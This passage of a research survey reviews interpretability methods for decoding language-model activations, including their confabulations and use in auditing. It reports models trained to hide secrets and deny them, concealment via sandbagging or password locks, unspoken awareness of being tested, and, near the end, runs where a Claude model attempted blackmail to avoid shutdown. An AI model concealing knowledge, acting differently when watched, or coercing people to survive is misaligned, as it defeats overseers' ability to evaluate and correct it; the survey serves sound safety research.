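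The researchers made this change only at the line break. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were then "mouse" and "house", at about equal rates, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Only about half of the attempts fully succeeded. Others produced odd lines, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, rather than adding the difference, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The partial success in Opus 4.6 may therefore be due to reading the wrong layer, although the plan might also be spread over several tokens.

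Steering with a vector made from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to say "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually answered with an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steering with the difference led to more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't name the answer, so it must have worked less directly. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the effect seemed not to occur through Anthropic's public API.

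### Do the explanations become more informative?

A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five evaluations in which they knew something the activation should contain. These included a classification task and a test of whether explanations revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the text. Scores on all five improved during training for all three Claude models.

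Some of the gains were small. On classification, Opus 4.6 already scored 83% before the later training and reached only 86% after it. The researchers suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation or may be hard to put into words, or that the test is noisy.

The FVE is also a poor guide for comparing models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet its NLA did best on four of the five evaluations. A language model that only read the source text would probably score highly on all five evaluations, so researchers can use them to tell whether an NLA is improving, but not whether it is needed.

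### Chalnev's independent version

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method. They also mention a similar unpublished proposal from 2023 by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt. Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a small-scale version for Qwen3-8B. Training starts with about 50,000 supervised examples like those for activation oracles, then continues with 4,000 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and the rebuilt activation, which reached about 0.8.

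This figure can't be converted directly into an FVE. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. The FVE would then be 0.6 if the average activation were zero, but 0.38 if the average had length 0.6.

Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions, and the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the original activation 95.7% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain enough information to tell activations apart, but they often keep the structure of a situation and change the details. For a text about Alice giving away apples, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

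Chalnev also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared the results with linear probes on the same activations.

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
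| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Language, after multilingual training | 99.5% | 78.5% |

The probes outperformed the descriptions every time. In a further test, the model read sums such as "4 * 7 =". A linear probe always identified the first digit of two-digit answers, but the descriptions never gave the full answer and had the first digit right in only 52% of cases. The first digit was easy to read from the activation, but the translation often failed to convey it. A probe is therefore the better choice for a researcher who already knows what to look for.

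Chalnev raises two objections that also apply to the larger NLAs. The reward favours any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state. Because the reconstructor is a version of the original model, the verbalizer can do this well by guessing the source text. The verbalizer may also solve a mathematics problem itself and report a result that the activation never contained.

### Questions or free descriptions?

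An activation oracle takes much less compute to train than an NLA. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on one H200. NLAs also take more compute to use, because they write about 500 tokens for every activation, while an oracle can answer a yes-or-no question in one word. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about five million tokens of explanation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard as roughly the practical limit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

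NLAs cover more cases than oracles do. An oracle's supervised questions must be ones researchers can already answer, and its performance on other questions depends on how well it generalizes. An NLA can train on activations from any text, and its explanations may include something nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA explanations referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

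But training rewards an NLA only for reporting what helps to rebuild the vector. Since the J-space accounts for only a small part of an activation's variance, an NLA could reach an FVE of 0.8 while omitting most of what the J-lens shows.

The question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, the oracle may pick a plausible reply without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording raised or lowered scores by up to 10 percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about a memorable brand name. NLAs also make things up, but no question steers them toward a particular invention.

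However, they are first trained on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what another model is thinking. Opus 4.5 sees the text but not the activation, so a summary can mention things the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this adds unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists to the end of training.

The two approaches can also be combined. After fine-tuning on the *LatentQA* questions, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer was a better oracle than a model with no earlier training in reading activations. However, more reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the resulting oracle. A model trained only to reproduce the tokens before an activation often did about as well with less compute. After the most training of this kind, it sometimes repeated the preceding text instead of answering the question.

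## Testing whether a translation is true of the activation

A verbalizer's claim that a text is about trademark law may come from the activation, from patterns the verbalizer learned from similar texts, or from generating words just to complete a fluent sentence. A confabulation is a specific claim that is false of the activation or its context. True claims and confabulations look alike in the output, so researchers need other ways to distinguish them.

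### Could the input text alone have produced the description?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeats earlier evaluations of Patchscopes and of the decoder that Pan and colleagues trained for *LatentQA*. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the translator has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

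| Model | Patchscopes | *LatentQA* decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

The decoder beat the baseline on a few kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% for Llama), but not on average. The decoder and the target were copies of the same model and had the same facts stored in their weights, so we can't tell from a correct answer which of them supplied it. The result therefore doesn't prove that the decoder didn't use what the target had computed.

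Li and colleagues then showed that a translator could succeed without using any of the target's knowledge. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. When the first model had the activations from every position, this method was about as accurate as the decoder on most kinds of question. The injectivity theorem already implies that activations determine the text, and this experiment shows that a trained model can recover enough of it to answer such questions.

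A better test uses a target and a translator trained on different facts. For example, the target might learn which country a person called Alice comes from, while the translator learns something else. In controlled experiments of this kind, Li and colleagues found that descriptions often reflected what the translator had learned. When the translator had learned something that the target hadn't, it made up answers based on its own training.

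Secret-word tests, however, show that translators can convey information that isn't in the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied four oracles for models that had each learned to hide one of 20 words. The activations came from prompts such as "Hint me", which never contain the word. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all 20 words and could be right at most 5% of the time. With them, the oracles named the word in 22% to 43% of cases. But a high score is evidence of such information only if a model that reads the text alone does worse.

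### Are the checkable claims true?

Claims about the source text are the easiest to check. For the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged 64% of claims about a text's theme to be true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Repeated claims were also more reliable than claims that appeared only once.

The rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstructions. The researchers had expected it to fall, because removing a true claim from an explanation tended to increase the reconstruction error more than removing a false one.

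Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. They had another language model split each explanation into single claims and compare each with the text up to the activation. In the trained NLAs, 78% to 84% of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. One text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the person's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation also discussed the real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

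The explanations became more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model answered a question about one text, such as who lent the book, using an explanation of either that text or the other one. Before the main training, it typically gave the correct answer 1.8 to 3 times as much probability with the matching explanation as with the other. Within a few hundred training updates, the ratio was 3.3 to 11. An explanation can evidently become more useful and less accurate at once. In the Jonn Hart example, even a wrong name shows that the text was giving someone's real name.

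The two studies may disagree because they used different models or different ways of counting. Lek and colleagues count every claim that the text neither states nor implies. This could include a correct description of what the model was about to write, so their percentages probably overstate how much of a translation is false of the activation. They also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. These correlations are weak evidence that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

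### Does reconstruction reward truth?

If false claims reliably made reconstructions worse, researchers could use reconstruction error to check each claim. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The verbalizer explained one activation from each of 40 conversations. When the reconstructor rebuilt an activation from its explanation, the closest of the 40 originals was the right one in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

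Another language model then rewrote the explanations so that one claim became false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The falsified explanations picked out the right activation in 94.9% of cases. Denamganaï also compared the reconstructions from the two versions. The original explanation gave the one closer to the activation only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with chance.

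The angles between the vectors explain why one false claim makes so little difference. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees. That movement is also almost perpendicular to the existing error, as two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually are. If one treats the angles as distances on a flat surface, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new error:

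$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

The false claim therefore adds only about 0.06 degrees, which is also what Denamganaï measured. An explanation of a different conversation adds almost 24 degrees, so telling conversations apart is easy. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average. By this measure, a true paraphrase scores worse than an explanation made false by changing a single word.

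The test has an important weakness, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model lacked support in the text. If "trademark" was already wrong, there is no reason "copyright" should make the reconstruction worse. The test may therefore underestimate how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones. It also covers only one NLA, and the direct comparison used just 35 conversations.

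*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this assumption by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, true or not. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes were also about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts from the activations than at recovering the general subject, so the activations may have lacked many of the details for the verbalizer to report.

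Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on artificial stories, where the content of every activation was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on certain false statements, so changing them made the reconstruction worse. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of this dependence disappeared, but the dependence on true statements remained. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code made of false claims. The translation test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used would not detect such a code, though the evidence for it so far comes from toy models.

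### Identifying a state is not explaining it

Even if a reconstruction test could detect every false claim about the text, it would not show whether an explanation is right about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description only has to identify the activation for the reconstructor to work. Suppose an explanation says "This state responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The part about vocabulary may be enough to identify the activation. The claim about the model's decision affects the score only insofar as its wording changes the reconstruction. A false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would score just as well if it left the reconstruction equally close to the activation.

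Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model represents Texas before it answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The feature's description implied a prediction about the model's behaviour that could have failed, and a good reconstruction doesn't test any such prediction.

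Editing NLA explanations has changed what models do, as when changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed a rhyme. This could be raised as an objection, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering experiment, rather than the reconstruction score, confirmed the explanation in those cases, which seems right. Their argument matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an activation encodes Texas, since a description that identifies the content already answers that. It matters most for claims about plans, beliefs and goals, which are harder to check against the text.

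### What squared error ignores

Lek and colleagues identified another limitation of the NLA's training objective. Suppose an explanation $z$ is compatible with several possible activations $H$, all of length one, and the reconstructor has to choose a single vector $u$ of length one. The squared error equals $2 - 2\,H \cdot u$, so the lowest average error it can achieve is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H - u \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

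where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with the explanation. Information that leaves this average unchanged can't lower the error.

In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, and the expected error is 2 whatever the reconstructor outputs. A true explanation that the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But right and left also average to zero, so the expected error is still 2, and training doesn't reward the explanation for including this information.

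Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise has moved the copy to a point halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two directions. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up", so the estimate moves towards the true activation. The verbalizer's reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels, which approximates how probable the explanation makes the activation. The reward for "horizontal" is about one bit higher than for an uninformative explanation.

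The table compares Flow-NLA with the researchers' ordinary NLAs. The last two columns show how well a language model could use the explanations to predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Claims without support, ordinary NLA | Claims without support, Flow-NLA | Behaviour score, ordinary NLA | Behaviour score, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
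| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims on all three models and made the explanations better written, but it lowered the behaviour score on two of them. Most of its claims are still unsupported. The example with four directions explains why ordinary training can ignore true information, but not why it produces false claims. The new reward doesn't require claims to be true either. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may account for part of the improvement.

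### Making the target model easier to decode

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the translator. The method, RECAP, attaches linear probes to a layer while the model trains, and adds their error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probes}}.$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep the chosen content linearly decodable. Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The chosen content was whether particular words appeared in the preceding text. Dingeto measured decodability with new probes, to make sure the model had not merely adapted to the attached ones. For 64 words, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without RECAP.

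The harm to language modelling depends on how much content the model has to keep decodable. With 64 words, the language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats per token, so the probability of a typical correct token fell by about 1%. This rise was within the margin of error. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats per token, and the probability fell by 13% to 18%.

A new verbalizer was also more accurate on the RECAP model. Of the words it claimed were in the text, 44% were there, compared with 6% for the model without RECAP. This is still low for content that a probe can decode so well, and Dingeto concludes that researchers should use probes to check the verbalizer's claims. On the RECAP model, such checks worked even when Dingeto inserted into each explanation the false word that gave the best reconstruction score. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the usual penalty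 for a false word, but the probe still separated true from false words with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the model without RECAP did no better than chance.

RECAP covers only content that someone chose in advance. For other words, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. Applying the method to a finished model requires further training. If developers later fine-tune the model without the attached probes, the benefit fades within a few hundred steps. RECAP also makes content decodable without ensuring that the model uses it. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

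### Blind spots and false confidence in oracles

An activation oracle has no reconstructor to check its answers. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make it less reliable. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on activations from each version. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

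Linear probes could still decode the word from these oracles' activations, so the information did reach them. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability in the output. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" but a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the secret because they were present throughout training but hardly ever helped with the training questions. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words. An auditor could guard against such blind spots by also using an oracle trained on the original model.

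Oracles would be more useful if they could flag their unreliable answers. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to measure confidence on the secret-word task. The table shows how well three of them separate correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by AUROC.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
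| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Probability when choosing among the 20 words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is correct. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time. In one test where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen3.6 oracle reported 100% confidence for both a correct answer and an incorrect one, but agreement among repeated samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

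Making the oracle choose from a list also raised its accuracy, from 22–43% to 53–65%. When it could write freely, most of its wrong answers were words such as "secret" or "password" that weren't on the list. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list and would have to rely on agreement among samples or on the probability of the oracle's answer. Neither is likely to reveal a blind spot, because Bersia and Gaintseva's fine-tuned oracles were often confident in a wrong word.

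### Using a translation as a hypothesis

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. The results above support that advice and suggest a procedure. A researcher can first compare an explanation's claims with the source text, and ask a language model that has read only the text for its own description. A claim that appears in both descriptions is little evidence that the activation contains anything beyond the text. Each remaining claim needs to be tested with an intervention whose result would differ if the claim were false.

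An intervention can show that an activation affects the model's output without showing that the description of it is correct. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation might encode a belief about the reward, the task instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that steering could have the same effect in each case. Asking the steered model which numbers the code rewards could help distinguish these, because a simple tendency towards odd numbers should not change its answer.

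Hidden goals are harder to confirm because researchers know the correct answer only for models they have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. For any other model, they have to predict what the supposed goal would make it do in untested situations, then check whether intervening on the activation changes that behaviour as predicted.

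## Unspoken knowledge and judgements found in models

Researchers have used these decoding methods to look for facts, secrets and motives that a model's output leaves out. Facts are the easiest to check because decoded answers can be compared with a database. Researchers have no such reference for a decoded suspicion or motive, so the evidence for it has to be indirect.

### Facts a model can recognize but doesn't produce

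Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models hold more facts than they express. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

The score can be external or internal. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of the word "True" when the model has to judge the answer. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activation after the model had read the question and the answer. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external score.

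One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
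| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

"Knowing" here means only that the probe ranks the right answers highest. It does so for all eight pairs, though it gives even the best answer a probability below one half.

The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one from their dataset if it was missing. The probe gave a higher $K$ than any external score in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when they counted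 only questions where no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and the model gave that answer a probability below 1%.

Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included a correct answer, so a method that can only choose among sampled answers cannot use much of the knowledge that the probe detects.

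A probe can far outperform a model's written answers simply because the model is biased toward one answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, which half of them did. The model answered "YES" every time, yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.89, so most of the knowledge missing from the written answers was present in the output distribution. This difference was lower for invalid conclusions but never fell below zero. Subtracting a constant from it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four solved examples had about the same effect. For an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of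 the logit difference.

A constant shift can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, so the shift cancels out. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This is more of a concern, because it means a probe could do well by responding to how an answer is worded. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training their probe on right and wrong answers that the model had written, but a classifier that reads only the text would be a more direct control.

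Researchers can also test for unexpressed knowledge without a probe. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a method that gives the model only the first token of the correct answer and has it produce the rest. As a control, the method also gives the model first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. The paper cites Calderon and colleagues' finding that frontier models are limited more by recalling facts than by storing them.

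### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers also know the right answer when they plant the secret themselves. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built the three kinds of secret-keeping model that Karvonen and colleagues later used to test activation oracles. The secrets are a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. The gender model tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. In one example, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender, while a vocabulary readout of its middle layers showed words related to "female". The researchers chose that example for its clarity, so they also ran a systematic test.

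In this test, a smaller language model acted as an auditor. It saw a conversation with the secret-keeping model, together with the output of one decoding method, and had to guess the secret. The logit lens supplied a list of tokens. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers picked out features with the score

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average strength on the selected tokens and $d_f$ is the fraction of ordinary tokens on which it is active. A feature with strength 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 18.4. A feature with strength 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5, since it probably says little about this conversation.

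On ordinary prompts, both methods raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same readouts didn't help when they were taken from the original models, before the secret training. The exception was the encoded instruction, where they helped slightly because the original model could already decode some base64. The useful information therefore came from what the models had learned about their secrets.

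Methods that need no access to activations worked better when the prompts asked for the secret directly. In prefilling, a researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Either prefilling or having the model write the user's next message let the auditor identify the encoded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. Almost no method revealed the secret word, though asking for it in another language helped.

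Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the decoding methods to the fact that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. The activations during such a refusal may not contain the secret in a readable form. An auditor may learn more from activations on a harmless request that the model can answer well only by using the secret.

Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to decode. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret, which made decoding look much too effective for the secret word. They then added at least ten times as many unrelated examples. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) claims more generally that how well interpretability methods work on a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained it into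 the model.

Sometimes an auditor needs to know whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't have one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method gives the model a question with several candidate answers and reads from its activations which one it recognizes as correct. Recognition scores were between 0.85 and 0.93 for models that concealed answers because of a prompt, training to underperform, or a password lock. After unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge, recognition fell to the level seen on questions the model had never been able to answer. The test requires a list of candidates that includes the right answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have.

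### An objection the model doesn't voice

The J-lens, which ranks words by how strongly an activation tends to make the model say them, can also reveal a model's reactions to a conversation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While a Claude chat model was still reading the user's sentence, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the prompt differed only in the dose, now 1,000 mg, it showed "safe" instead. In the base model, the J-lens showed words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

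In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" in capitals rose in the J-lens, much more than when they started the reply with the preferred option or with a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases the model left this reaction unspoken and argued for the imposed option. After factual errors and choices that clearly didn't fit a described person, it almost always corrected the text or ended its reply. The controls connect "BUT" to the model's own preferences, but they don't show whether this representation affects the model's behavior.

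### Awareness of being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Developers therefore check whether a model recognizes tests, usually by having another model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that this isn't enough, because a model can get better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But unprompted, it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

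Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. One of their tests puts the model in a simulated company where an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down. The model also learns that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

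To measure how common this is, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the NLA explanations for those tokens. They counted the model as aware of a test in a transcript if even one explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed evaluation awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's text never mentioned a test. Anthropic reported rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts (4%), but both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated 4% as a rough noise level.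 With only 50 transcripts, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model took a conversation for a test. The researchers instead changed conditions in ways that should raise or lower its credence, meaning the probability it assigns to being tested, and checked whether the NLA readings followed:

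- **Tests and real use.** They compared evaluations with ordinary conversations, which should seem less like tests. The readings were generally higher on the evaluations.
- **Steering.** They computed the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model is undergoing testing and for a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to the activations raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
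- **Realistic wording.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is partly circular. The researchers added a direction associated with testing to the activations that the NLA then described, so an NLA that only detected that direction would pass the test. In three alignment tests, however, steering away from the direction also made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, which indicates that the direction affects the model's own behaviour.

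An NLA reading of 20% on an evaluation means that 20% of the transcripts had at least one sampled explanation that mentioned a test. The model need not assign a 20% probability to being tested. The reading also depends on how many tokens are sampled. If each explanation had an independent 2% chance of mentioning a test, about 18% of transcripts would count as aware with 10 tokens per transcript, and about 64% with 50. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of spoken awareness, because only 50 tokens were sampled from responses of several thousand, and even tokens next to an explicit remark didn't produce matching explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

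The verbalizer may also recognize tests by itself, because it began as a copy of Opus 4.6. One explanation described an activation as "consistent with swebench task format", but the activation may have encoded only the features of a programming problem, and the verbalizer may have added the benchmark's name. Rewriting the prompts can't rule this out, because it removes the same clues for both models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbalizer limited to one activation has less opportunity to make such inferences than a model answering a follow-up question about the whole transcript.

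#### Removing awareness from the blackmail test

Researchers have used the J-lens to change this kind of awareness and observed what the model did. *Verbalizable Representations* describes the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model read about the affair, the J-lens showed "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". When the shutdown was announced, it showed "threat" and "survival". The J-lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

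The researchers chose about thirty tokens that indicated an artificial situation, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ablated their J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| | Unchanged model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

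This is stronger evidence than a readout, because the model's choices changed along with what it wrote. In some runs it treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only option. In the other 93% it still didn't attempt blackmail, usually because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend solely on recognizing the test. The researchers had picked the tokens from readouts of the same six prompts, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a new scenario.

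#### A test with labels

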